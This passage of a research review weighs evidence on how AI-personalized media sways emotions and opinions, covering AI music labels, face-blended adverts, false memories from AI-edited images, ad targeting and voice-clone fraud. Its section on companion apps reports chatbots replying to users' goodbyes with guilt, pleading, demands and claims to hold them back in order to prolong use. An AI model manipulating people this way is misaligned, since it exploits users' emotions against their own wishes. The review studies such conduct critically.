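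A second experiment used only AI-generated music. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) made 76 instrumental tracks with the music generators Suno and Stable Audio and played 18 of them to each of 178 people. They told one group that AI had made the tracks and another that the tracks came from film soundtracks. They told a third group that the tracks were a mixture, and this group had to guess the origin of each. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they felt each of nine emotions.

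When the researchers compared each track's average ratings, felt emotion was 28.8 under the soundtrack label, 23.4 under the AI label and 21.9 among the people who had to guess. Liking followed the same pattern. The possibility that AI had made a track was apparently enough to lower the response, though having to guess may also have distracted people from the music.

The result became less certain after the analysis adjusted for differences between listeners, including their attitudes to AI. The soundtrack label then added 3.5 points of felt emotion, with a range from −1.2 to 8.2. Stammer and colleagues conclude that attitudes largely drove the original difference. But the study assigned the labels at random, so attitudes should have been similar across the groups. It also measured attitudes after the music, when the labels could already have influenced the answers. I think a more likely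 explanation is that about 60 listeners per group are too few to measure an effect of this size.

People who were more favourable to AI still liked the tracks more and felt more emotion, whatever label they saw. Suno's tracks scored 4.4 points higher on felt emotion than Stable Audio's, a gap about as large as the estimated effect of the label.

Stammer and colleagues summarize earlier label experiments, which also had mixed results. Some found no penalty for music labeled as AI-made. In one series, the AI label lowered people's liking of classical excerpts but not of electronic music, which listeners may expect to sound artificial. In another, people rated identical piano performances higher when they believed the pianist was human. The penalty seems real in some settings, but its size depends on the genre and the listener.

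### Songs about the listener's own life

None of the music in these label experiments was about the listener, so the experiments only partly test Kenneth Aigen's view that a personal song matters because other people have seen and heard the person it is about. A listener may care much more about who wrote a verse about their mother than about who composed a calming instrumental.

Jin's review describes no study that gave people songs with lyrics about their own lives. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the review excluded studies that relied only on self-reported feelings, as a study of personal songs might well do. The closest experiment in the review used a generative model to write melodies from the parts of songs that each of ten workers' brains had responded to best. The workers rated their satisfaction with the melodies 3.9 out of 5, but there was no control group, and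 the melodies contained nothing about their lives. The music that *NoRe* made from people's journals was closer in content, but that study also lacked a control.

The existing studies suggest why such songs would be hard to test. Someone who orders a song about a dead parent knows that it is theirs and that software made it, and has usually written the request. Each of these could change their response before the music starts. People who dislike AI are also unlikely to order one, so customers will probably show less of the label penalty than the volunteers in these experiments. The penalty may be larger for someone who receives the song unasked, from a relative or a company, and learns afterwards how it was made.

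## Pictures, videos and stories that feature the viewer

Songs about the listener's own life are hard to test, but psychologists have put people's own faces into pictures for about twenty years. A researcher can keep the politician, product or exercise the same and change only whose face appears. Until recently, someone had to build each likeness from photographs with graphics software. Much of the evidence therefore comes from small studies whose images would look crude today.

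### A politician who looks like the voter

Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008), in *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, blended photographs of politicians with photographs of the people who would judge them, so that each person saw a politician who looked slightly like them. They ran three studies over three years, one with George Bush and John Kerry, one with Charlie Crist and Jim Davis, and one with eight possible 2008 presidential candidates, some famous and others obscure. The paper's abstract mentions over 1,000 voters, though a Stanford press report says the researchers morphed the photographs of about 600 people.

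The resemblance helped candidates among people who did not know them well or did not fully share their party or positions. None of the people it swayed could tell that the picture was a blend. The press report says that similarity was enough to win these people's votes, but the studies measured how people judged the candidates, not how they voted. A commentator at Good Authority, a politics site, thought the same findings also showed important limits on how much a candidate's looks can change an election. Both readings fit the results, because a candidate's face matters less to voters who know the candidates and have a party.

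People can disagree with the tailored arguments in the persuasion experiments, but they can't discount a blended face's resemblance to them if they haven't noticed it.

### Adverts that show the viewer

An advertiser can also show customers themselves, which the Indian retailer's WhatsApp videos did not do. In one early set of experiments, people who saw themselves with a product liked the brand more and were more willing to buy it than people who saw a stranger with the product. In another, participants in a virtual environment preferred the clothing brand their virtual self wore to the brand other figures wore.

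In a later experiment with 63 people, described in *Self-endorsing in Digital Advertisement*, participants liked unfamiliar brands more when the advert included both their own name and picture than when it included only their picture or neither. The proposed explanation is self-referencing, the idea that people take in new information by connecting it with themselves.

These experiments compared media featuring the viewer with media featuring a stranger or nobody, so they could not show the effect of partial resemblance. In 2026 Arno De Caigny and Gudrun Roose tested AI-generated faces that resembled the viewer to different degrees. According to the Advertising Research Foundation's *Issue Summary* (2026), purchase intentions across two studies rose with resemblance up to about 57% similarity and then fell. The foundation suggests that a closer likeness may cause discomfort, seem intrusive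 or make people notice the attempt to persuade them.

The Advertising Research Foundation's *Inside the Journal of Advertising Research* recommends the figure to practitioners as a guardrail. But the 57% score comes from the researchers' own method of comparing images, and another method could score the same two faces differently. The result also concerns what people said they would buy. It doesn't contradict the older experiments, because an exact likeness could be less effective than a partial one and still more effective than a stranger's face.

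### Watching oneself exercise

In *Virtual Self-Modeling* (Fox and Bailenson, 2009), 63 students exercised with two-pound weights while wearing a virtual-reality headset. For 22 of them, the headset showed an avatar with their own face that grew 1% narrower with each repetition and 1% wider with every three seconds they stood still. Another 22 saw an avatar with their face whose body never changed, and 19 saw an empty room. After a compulsory session and a two-minute rest, the students could stop or keep exercising.

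Students with the changing avatar did 16 more repetitions on average, compared with 1.7 for those with the unchanging one and 0.6 for those in the empty room. The condition explained 27% of the variation between students, a large effect. But the standard deviation in the first group was 19, larger than the average, so some students probably did a great many repetitions and others few or none.

The unchanging avatar made almost no difference, so the students' own face did not motivate them by itself. All the changing avatars also had the student's face, so the experiment could not show whether the face added to their effect. In a second experiment, people exercised significantly more when they saw their own avatar than when they saw a stranger's, whether the avatar lost or gained weight.

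In a third experiment, people watched their own avatar run, a stranger's avatar run, or their own avatar stand around. A day later, those who had seen themselves running reported more exercise than the others. They also felt more confident that they could exercise, according to the magazine The Psychologist. However, the follow-up relied on self-reports, and people who had just watched themselves run could have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear.

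Fox, Bailenson and Ricciardi measured sweating, which is hard to fake, in ten people. Participants sweated most when they watched their own avatar running or a stranger's avatar standing still. The response to the running avatar might explain why watching it leads to exercise, but the response to the idle stranger has no obvious explanation, and ten people are too few to show whether it would recur.

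More recent work with generative AI partly confirms these results. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, put participants' faces onto short videos of fitter people exercising. They also gave participants encouragement in their own cloned voices, which GPT-4o wrote from a daily questionnaire. In a one-week trial with 28 people, the videos improved performance, but the voice messages had no significant effect. With only nine or ten people in each group, the trial would probably have missed any benefit smaller than about one standard deviation.

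A second trial, with 31 people, compared the videos with a control group for four weeks. The video group kept its higher level of performance, but its improvement slowed after two weeks. Interviews suggested that people had grown used to the videos and had also adopted the fitter version of themselves as a goal. Most of the other experiments with likenesses measured the effect of a single exposure, so they would miss a slowdown like this.

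Hearing oneself may still have an emotional effect, despite the voice result. He and colleagues cite earlier work in which a modified version of a person's own voice altered their emotions, and exercise performance would not necessarily reveal such a change. The purpose of the media may also matter. People who exercise every day presumably want to look fitter, whereas people who see their own face in an advert may not want the product. That could be why a close likeness helped in the exercise videos but lowered purchase intentions in the adverts.

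### Writing a story about one's own future

Some systems place people in an imagined future without using their faces. He and colleagues cite a conversational agent that posed as the user's future self, reduced anxiety and made people identify more strongly with that future self.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write a story about how a policy might affect their own lives. The user fills in a form about their circumstances. One language model writes an opening scene from the answers, another predicts what would happen to the user, and a third combines the two into a plot. As the user continues the story, a fourth model suggests a few words at each pause. Early testers objected when this model finished a sentence such as "I was..." with a feeling they did not have, so the researchers instructed it to leave thoughts and emotions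 to the writer.

The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about American science funding. One group spent about six minutes writing about a scenario in which cuts to training grants had caused a 14-month wait for a specialist. Another read an expert-written story about a new therapy that cured a girl's cancer. A third used the same system as the first group to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. In the second experiment, with 894 people, the scenario was a cyberattack on satellites, and the expert-written story was on the same subject.

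The researchers measured closeness (how near the risk felt to people's own lives) and support for related policies. The table gives the effect of writing the personal story, in standard deviations.

| Outcome and topic | Compared with the expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Closeness, satellites | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
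| Policy support, satellites | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The measure of closeness overlaps with the task, because one question was whether people could clearly imagine how funding cuts might affect them personally, and the first group had just spent six minutes doing that. The change in policy support is more informative, and it was substantial for satellites.

Ashkinaze and colleagues think the topics produced different results because people already had firmer views about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as the other topic. Among people who knew little about science funding, the personal story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story. Among the others, it had almost no effect. Similarly, a voter's resemblance to a candidate mattered more when the candidate was unfamiliar. But the two story experiments measured support with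 different questions, which may account for some of the difference between the topics.

Neither experiment isolated the effect of personalization. The personal story had a different plot from the expert's story, and people helped write it. It also had a different topic from the unrelated writing. A group that wrote about the same satellite attack happening to an invented person would have shown how much the personal details added. The researchers also measured opinions immediately, and in an earlier experiment, the opinion changes after AI conversations had mostly faded within months.

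People's attitudes to AI made no detectable difference, unlike in some experiments with AI-generated music. One reason may be that participants did much of the writing themselves, accepting only 4,068 of the system's 23,496 suggestions (about one in six).

Specific details helped some people imagine the events but made others doubt them. In the first experiment, the 14-month wait was the second most common theme both in answers about what had worked and in answers about what had not. Some people did not believe that patients would wait so long, while others accepted the wait but not that funding cuts had caused it. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, at 29 of 78 substantive criticisms, and one person called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Opinions still changed more in this experiment than in the other, so these doubts did not stop the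 stories from persuading people overall.

The system could also get a person's life wrong, which isn't a risk with stories about strangers. Two people reported suggestions with untrue details, such as a phone call to an aunt who had died. Others became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. This problem accounted for about one in eight complaints in the first experiment.

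### Edited pictures and false memories

Edited media about the past can change what people think happened, whereas people who write a story about their future know that it is invented. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues showed 200 Americans 24 images, including a wedding, politicians and an astronaut, for two minutes in all. Participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes and saw a second set. For some groups, the researchers had used AI to alter 12 of the images, for example by removing a military uniform or changing a woman's expression, or to turn the images into five-second videos. They then asked everyone what the original images had shown.

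| What people saw the second time | False memories, as a share of the 12 test images | Confidence in them (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The original images | 18.9% | 4.5 |
| AI videos of the original images | 23.7% | 4.4 |
| AI-edited images | 31.4% | 5.0 |
| AI videos of the edited images | 38.7% | 5.4 |

The videos of edited images roughly doubled the rate of false memories, from about 2.3 errors in 12 with the original images to about 4.6. People made some errors even with the original images because they also forget details and guess.

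Confidence in the false memories was 1.19 times as high after the edited videos as after the originals, while confidence in correct memories did not change significantly. The confidence result is less certain than the result for the number of false memories, because its overall test gave a P value of 0.035, which would not meet the stricter threshold of about 0.007 that the researchers used for several other tests.

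The images in the second set were labeled as enhanced, and participants knew they were looking at filtered versions, but they still formed false memories. Because every group saw a label, the experiment can't show whether the labels reduced false memories.

These were stock images that participants had seen only minutes earlier. People have many other memories of their own wedding, which might protect them from a false detail, but after twenty years the photographs may be most of what they have left. The best evidence about personal memories comes from older experiments that did not use AI. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe one in which half the participants developed complete or partial false memories after seeing a fake photograph of their childhood. The participants also went through three interviews with guided imagery, so the photograph was not the only influence.

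People can form false memories without seeing a picture. In a well-known experiment, researchers led 25% of participants to remember being lost in a shopping mall as children, and a larger recent replication found 35%. An invented verse about a listener's childhood might therefore have a similar effect, though songs usually come without an interviewer insisting that the event happened.

The 2024 experiment used video software that is now two years old. More realistic clips might distort memory further, but its results don't show whether they would. People may also value an edited picture while remembering that it is false. The title of *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026), a paper on photo editing with generative AI, describes that response.

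### Voices and faces of the dead

Pataranutaporn and colleagues mention people on TikTok who use AI to animate photographs of dead relatives. They argue that such clips could make real memories of a person harder to tell from invented ones. Their experiment makes this plausible but did not test it. It tested memory of details in strangers' photographs, such as whether there was a stop sign, which is very different from memory of one's mother.

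Winnie Anderson-Brown's tears of joy and the hologram that a son commissioned of his father are evidence that some people want these simulations and may find comfort in them, but they don't establish how often that happens. People who found a simulation distressing, or who refused to watch it, are less likely to write to a newspaper or appear on a technology podcast. Comfort on the first day could also turn into distress later, or fade as the exercise videos' effect on improvement did. It would be useful to compare the effects of a simulation with those of an old recording of the same person, since many families already have one.

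The experiments with likenesses give little guidance on whether simulated relatives influence people, because the cloned voice in the exercise trial was the participant's own and the blended faces belonged to politicians. Fraudsters who clone a living relative's voice depend on the victim believing the call is real, whereas the son knew his father was dead. A voice might keep some of its authority even when the listener knows software produced it, but this is conjecture.

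An old recording contains only what the person said, but whoever controls a simulation of a dead person can add advice, an apology or a recommendation to buy something, and the dead person can't object.

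## Feeds, companion apps and scams: what deployed systems show

Researchers rely on audits, leaked documents and crime reports to find out whether companies and criminals already use people's emotions for profit. This evidence can show that a practice exists, how common it is and whom it hurts, but it rarely shows how much personalization added to the effect, because no similar group received an untailored version for comparison.

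### Facebook's experiment on emotional contagion

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014) is the best-known test of emotion in a live product, though it did not use AI-generated media. For one week in January 2012, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock changed what 689,003 Facebook users saw in the News Feed, the stream of posts from their friends, to test whether moods spread between people who are not talking directly.

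Software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. One experiment hid some positive posts from users' feeds, and a parallel one hid some negative posts. Each time a user loaded the feed, each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID. The post stayed visible on the page of the friend who wrote it. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

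The researchers then counted emotional words in users' own posts. When feeds had fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. When feeds had fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. These effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. By comparison, a single open conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. The roughly 620,000 people who posted that week wrote about 200 words each, so the largest change amounts to one fewer positive word for every five people.

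Kramer and his co-authors argued that even the smallest effect mattered because, at Facebook's size, it would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. But the words people post are an indirect measure of what they feel. Someone who has just read several cheerful posts may hold back a gloomy one without feeling any happier. The researchers replied that hiding negative posts also produced more positive words, which copying alone can't explain. Asking some users how they felt would have been a better test.

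The experiment had a larger effect on how much people wrote. Hiding positive posts cut the number of words by 3.3%, and hiding negative posts cut it by 0.3%. A company that wants more activity therefore has a reason to keep emotional posts in the feed, whatever their effect on mood. The experiment did not test personalization, because the software applied the same rule to everyone, regardless of what might affect a particular person.

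The argument over consent drew more attention than the results. Users had accepted Facebook's data policy when they signed up, and the researchers treated this as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them worked, decided that its ethics rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. According to *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the digital social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, critics objected mainly that users had given no further consent and that there was no meaningful outside ethical review.

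In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the American rules on human research. He was still concerned that it might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out. Facebook and the lead author apologized. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) notes that the backlash surprised the company, the researchers and the journal.

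Researchers can study emotional contagion without altering people's feeds. *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (Ferrara and Yang, 2015) observed a random sample of Twitter users for a week. However, people who follow each other often react to the same news, so Ferrara and Yang had to separate contagion from shared experience statistically. Random assignment does this more reliably, but researchers usually need the platform's cooperation to use it.

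### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Unlike Facebook's feed, which passed on the emotions of real friends, companion apps generate emotional messages themselves, through a chatbot that acts as a friend, partner or confidant. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these apps respond when users say goodbye. In records from three chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included an explicit farewell, and the share exceeded half among some of the longest conversations. The software can therefore often detect that a user is about to leave.

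De Freitas and colleagues audited six popular apps, collecting 200 replies to farewells from each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then said goodbye. They call these "real farewells" in their abstract, but no person was trying to leave. The audit shows how the apps reply to simulated users, and real users might get such replies more or less often.

| App | Replies judged manipulative |
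|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. Including Flourish, it is about 31%.

Two of the researchers judged the replies and almost always agreed, but they had built the categories from the same replies. The most common tactic, in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. A friend might say the same without being called manipulative, so a stricter definition of manipulation would give a lower rate. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot (21%), pressed the user for an answer (20%) or hinted at something the user would miss (16%). In 13%, the chatbot wrote as if it could physically stop the user from leaving.

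Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion app can operate without these tactics. But one app isn't enough to show that the business model explains the difference. De Freitas and colleagues also leave open whether developers ask for such replies or the replies emerge from how the models are trained.

To measure the effect on users, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with Jessie, a GPT-4 companion, for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit, and people could stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the same manipulative replies, or a curt neutral one, from an imaginary app. They rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app and how liable the company should be.

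| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intent to quit | Perceived liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 58 |
| Hint at something left unsaid | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 64 |
| Refusal to let the person go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 76 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 61 |
| Complaint that it is too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 66 |
| Plea not to be abandoned | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 76 |

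All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The researchers' headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is large partly because most people sent nothing after a neutral goodbye. The most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds.

That reply was the hint that Jessie had one more thing to say. Unlike a neutral goodbye, it leaves the conversation open. A fairer control would have kept the conversation open without emotion, for example with a practical question. Without such a control, the experiment can't show how much of the extra time came from emotional pressure.

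Most people who kept chatting were still trying to leave. In a sample of 250 conversations in which people wrote at least once more, the person repeated that they were leaving in 75%. In 43%, people answered politely, sometimes even after Jessie had written that it was grabbing them by the arm. One participant reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

Participants' ratings suggest that people kept writing out of curiosity and anger, with no sign that enjoyment or guilt played a part. People gave these ratings after the chat had ended, so what they did next may have influenced their memory of the moment. The finding about enjoyment is more secure because, in a second experiment with 1,160 people, enjoyment was the same after the hint as after the neutral goodbye, while curiosity was at least 15 points higher after the hint.

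The later backlash was mainly against the cruder tactics. Refusing to let people go raised the intention to quit by 28 points, and pleading raised it by 24. Both also made people more likely to say that they would warn others and that the company deserved to be sued. The hint had no detectable effect on any of these measures. A company that tested replies by counting minutes of use and complaints would therefore probably end up with the hint, the tactic that people are least likely to object to. However, the ratings only measured intentions after a single message from an imaginary app, and De Freitas and colleagues did not follow anyone to see who actually left.

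The audit and the experiments also provide little evidence about personalization. The audit used new accounts or fresh conversations, so the apps had almost no information about the user beyond four messages. In the experiments, everyone in a group got the same scripted reply. The hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to require much rapport. But fifteen minutes is very different from a year of daily conversation, and nobody has tested a plea that mentions the user's own loneliness or their late mother. All the participants were adults, though many users of these apps are teenagers.

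### Moods as advertising data

Advertisers might want to know someone's mood to time their adverts. The main dispute over whether a platform has offered this began in May 2017, when the newspaper The Australian reported on a leaked Facebook document. The evidence consists of that document, company statements, a former executive's allegations and some internal messages.

BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers* describes a 23-page Facebook document. The document explained how algorithms could analyse young people's posts and contacts to work out when they felt "worthless", "insecure" or "stressed", and how advertisers could reach users as young as 14 when they needed a confidence boost. This is good evidence that someone at Facebook had worked on the idea and presented it as useful to advertisers, but it does not show that any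 advertiser used it.

Facebook's *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) denied that the company offered tools for targeting people by emotional state. The company acknowledged the analysis but said that it was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, relied on anonymous and aggregated data, and was never used to guide adverts. It also admitted that it had not put the work through its usual review process.

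Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former global policy director whom the company fired in 2017, alleges much more. In her written answers to a Senate committee, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), she says that Meta, as the company is now called, systematically identified teenagers in a fragile emotional state and sold advertisers access to them. She cites 2016 marketing research on how brands could "tap into emotions" and a patent application for inferring personality from people's communications. These show that the company was interested in the subject, but companies patent many things they never use. Tech Policy Press reports that Meta dismissed her memoir as a mixture of old claims and false ones.

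The internal messages, which the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in a letter to Meta (Grassley, 2025), bear more directly on Facebook's denial. Joel Kaplan, then Facebook's vice-president for global public policy, asked colleagues whether they were indeed unable to confirm that the company did not target people by insecurity or feeling. Rob Sherman, then its deputy chief privacy officer, answered, "That's correct, unfortunately."

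Sherman may have meant that Facebook did such targeting, or that advertisers could reach insecure teenagers indirectly, through interests such as dieting, which would make a flat denial unsafe. Either way, the company's public statement expressed more certainty than its staff had. Grassley also repeated an allegation by Wynn-Williams that deleting a selfie could expose a girl to adverts for beauty products, but the messages he quoted don't mention this.

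Capitol Releases' *Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta’s Emotional Targeting of Children* reports that the three senators later said Meta had neither fully answered nor questioned the accuracy of the records. Grassley was still questioning Meta in July 2026, according to MLex's *US senator queries Meta on whistleblower firings over youth online privacy* (2026). The public evidence establishes that Facebook had studied teenagers' emotions for marketers, but it is still unknown how many teenagers saw an advert because of their mood or whether they bought anything as a result.

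### Private chats as advertising data

Conversations with chatbots require less guesswork, since people often describe their feelings directly and some companies openly say they use chats for advertising. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and adverts they see. In its example, someone who chats about hiking then sees adverts for hiking boots. MacRumors (2025) points out that users can opt out only by not using the AI, although the change did not initially apply in the European Union or the United Kingdom. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) found that the revised Facebook policy covers prompts, the AI's answers and what other people tell the AI about a user.

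Meta says it does not use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people adverts. Emotions are not on the list. Depression would presumably count as health, but it is less clear whether loneliness or a breakup would. Meta did not say in its announcement whether it uses such disclosures for advertising.

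OpenAI shows adverts to ChatGPT users on its Free and Go plans. In August 2026, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that OpenAI chose the adverts by the topic of the current conversation, without using past chats or saved memories. In October, *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email* (Cox, 2026) reported that advertisers can also upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI matches to its users. Cox's publication, 404 Media, found this by running its own adverts.

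According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026), OpenAI replied that advertisers need at least 25,000 matched users to target a list and can't see which individuals matched. This limits what an advertiser can do to one person, but a list of that size could still consist of people with something painful in common, such as customers of a funeral business.

*Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) found adverts in Microsoft Copilot and in Google's AI answers in Search, but none in Claude, Perplexity or the Gemini app as of 6 December 2026.

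These accounts rest mostly on what companies say, but two audits measured where the data went. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, examined the websites of 42 AI chat platforms, including specialist ones for health and legal questions. They recorded which outside companies received data and which user action triggered each transfer. Twenty-one platforms sent conversation titles to outside trackers, and nine sent users' exact prompts. Many also sent trackers the user's email address, which can tie a conversation to a named person.

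*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) studied nine prominent chatbots, including their mobile versions, and found similar leaks. Some services also published conversations at links without access controls, so trackers could read them in full. A conversation's title alone can reveal a lot if the subject is a divorce or a diagnosis.

The audits show that private material reaches advertising and tracking companies. They can't show what those companies did with it, or whether anyone timed or worded an advert to suit a person's distress. The uses Meta and OpenAI have described all involve choosing adverts, not generating them from someone's private conversation.

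### Fraud in a relative's voice or face

Fraud causes the most direct harm of the practices considered here. Criminals use AI to copy a person's voice or face and then ask someone who knows that person for money. Bengio and colleagues report documented cases in which executives approved transfers of millions to fraudsters and ordinary people sent smaller sums to someone posing as a loved one. In one study they cite, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. A frightened parent on a poor phone line may be easier to fool than people in a listening test, though a parent also knows the voice better.

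Bengio and colleagues found no comprehensive, reliable statistics on how often such fraud happens or how much harm it does. Most of the evidence comes from journalism and databases of reported incidents, and some victims stay silent out of embarrassment. The number of incidents involving AI-generated content in a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has risen significantly since 2021, but that count includes sexual deepfakes as well as fraud, and it can also rise because journalists are paying more attention.

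Even an accurate total would not show what personalization contributed. A call in a daughter's voice is personalized because it would mean nothing to a stranger, but it also involves a false identity and usually an emergency that leaves no time to check. Callers pretended to be relatives in trouble long before anyone could clone a voice, so impersonation and urgency can work without AI. In the company frauds, an employee who obeys a fake executive may be responding to authority rather than affection.

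No published figures show how much a familiar voice or personal details add to a scam's success. As an invented example, suppose that 4 people in 1,000 pay when a stranger claims to be a relative, 9 pay when the caller has the relative's voice, and 10 pay when the caller also mentions details of the victim's life. The voice would then account for five of the ten losses and the personal details for one, but a bank would see only the total. The experiments on tailored arguments are a poor substitute for these missing figures because they measured opinions and did not deceive participants about who was speaking.

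Nobody could ethically run this test on the public, but banks and police could learn something by asking victims in the cases they already handle whether they recognized the voice, what the caller knew about them and how long they had to decide. If the false identity matters most, calling the relative back on a known number should stop most of these frauds, however much the caller knows about the family.

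## How far personalization could increase influence

Bank records can't show how much a familiar voice contributed to a fraud, and companies rarely publish how much tailoring adds to the effect of a feed or a companion app. One way to judge how influential personalized media could become is to identify what the gain from personalization depends on and whether AI is changing any of those factors.

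### What the gain depends on

Let e(i, m) be the effect of message m on person i, meaning how far it moves that person compared with no message. The gain from personalization is then

(average over people of the highest e(i, m) for each person) − (highest average e(i, m) of any single message).

The gain from personalization is the effect a sender achieves by giving each person the message that works best on them, minus the effect of giving everyone the best single message.

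Suppose a personal story moves half of an audience 6 points and a set of statistics moves them 2, and the effects are reversed for the other half. Sending everyone the same message moves the audience 4 points on average. A sender who knows which half each person belongs to can move everyone 6 points, so tailoring adds 2. If the sender guesses correctly 75% of the time, the average is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5, so tailoring adds 1, while guessing at random adds nothing.

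Suppose each of two messages suits half the audience, and people move 4.5 points after the message that suits them and 3.5 after the other. Each message would then move people 4 points on average, and perfect tailoring would add only half a point.

| How often the sender guesses correctly | Gain when responses are 6 and 2 | Gain when responses are 4.5 and 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | 0.5 |
| 75% of the time | 1 | 0.25 |
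| 58% of the time | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 50% of the time (chance) | 0 | 0 |

The 58% row is roughly how well Facebook Likes identified introverts in the 2017 campaigns.

Tailoring can add influence only if people differ in which message works best on them. If the story works best on everyone, the sender has no reason to tailor, even if it moves some people 10 points and others 1. In the first example, matched messages would outperform mismatched ones by 4 points (6 against 2), twice the most that tailoring can add.

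Tailoring also helps a sender avoid showing a message to people it would put off. If a story moved half the audience 6 points towards the sender and the other half 4 points away, showing it to everyone would shift the whole audience by 1 point on average, while showing it only to the receptive half would shift that average by 3. *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire* (2021) suggests that such audiences exist. It reanalysed climate adverts aimed at Republicans and found that a model could distinguish people likely to respond well from those likely to respond badly.

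### How much people differ

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown, partly because persuasion is difficult however well a message suits its audience. Simon and Altay applied the argument to elections in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025). If they are right, people's responses are closer to 4.5 and 3.5 than to 6 and 2.

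Ben Tappin, David Rand and colleagues ran one of the few tests that made the right comparison, between tailored adverts and the best single advert. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes how they first tested many video adverts about an immigration bill and universal basic income on more than 23,000 people. They then showed over 5,000 others either the best single advert, a random one, or the one a model predicted would work best on that person. The tailored adverts could be 70% more effective than the best single advert. If the single advert moved opinion by 3 points, the tailored ones could move it by about 5.

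Tailoring to one characteristic, such as party, worked as well as tailoring to several. The gain varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. Rand summarized targeting as often a good idea but "clearly not mind control".

*Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* (Sheldon, DeShazo and Friscia, 2023) found a smaller gain for light bulbs. The researchers showed each of 1,802 American adults a message about saving money, the environment or American energy independence, then asked them to choose between pairs of bulbs, with the last choice a real purchase. From these choices, they estimated that showing everyone the energy independence message would cut energy use by 4.6%, and that showing each consumer their best message would cut it by up to 5.7%. The second figure comes from a simulation, and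 nobody received messages chosen this way.

Experiments with AI-written political messages have mostly found smaller gains from personalization. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared messages tailored to people's real characteristics, messages tailored to the wrong characteristics, and the best untailored message. All three persuaded people, but on average the accurately tailored messages were no more persuasive than the untailored one. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, persuasive messages moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly improved on a single generic message. In their summary of the field, Bengio and colleagues report gains of about 3 percentage points in some studies and small or no effects in others.

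These experiments cannot measure the maximum gain from personalization, because nobody can show a person one message, erase its effect and then try another. Researchers can test only particular ways of tailoring, so a small gain may mean that people respond alike or that the tailoring was poor.

Researchers could separate these explanations by sending the same people dozens of messages in different styles, on many topics, over several months. If people who respond more to stories on one topic reliably do so on others, a sender could tailor messages to that tendency.

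People clearly differ more in the music that moves them, as the experiments with swapped favourites showed. Those experiments exaggerate the gain from tailoring, but they suggest that it could strengthen feelings more than it could change opinions.

### Private data and wrong guesses

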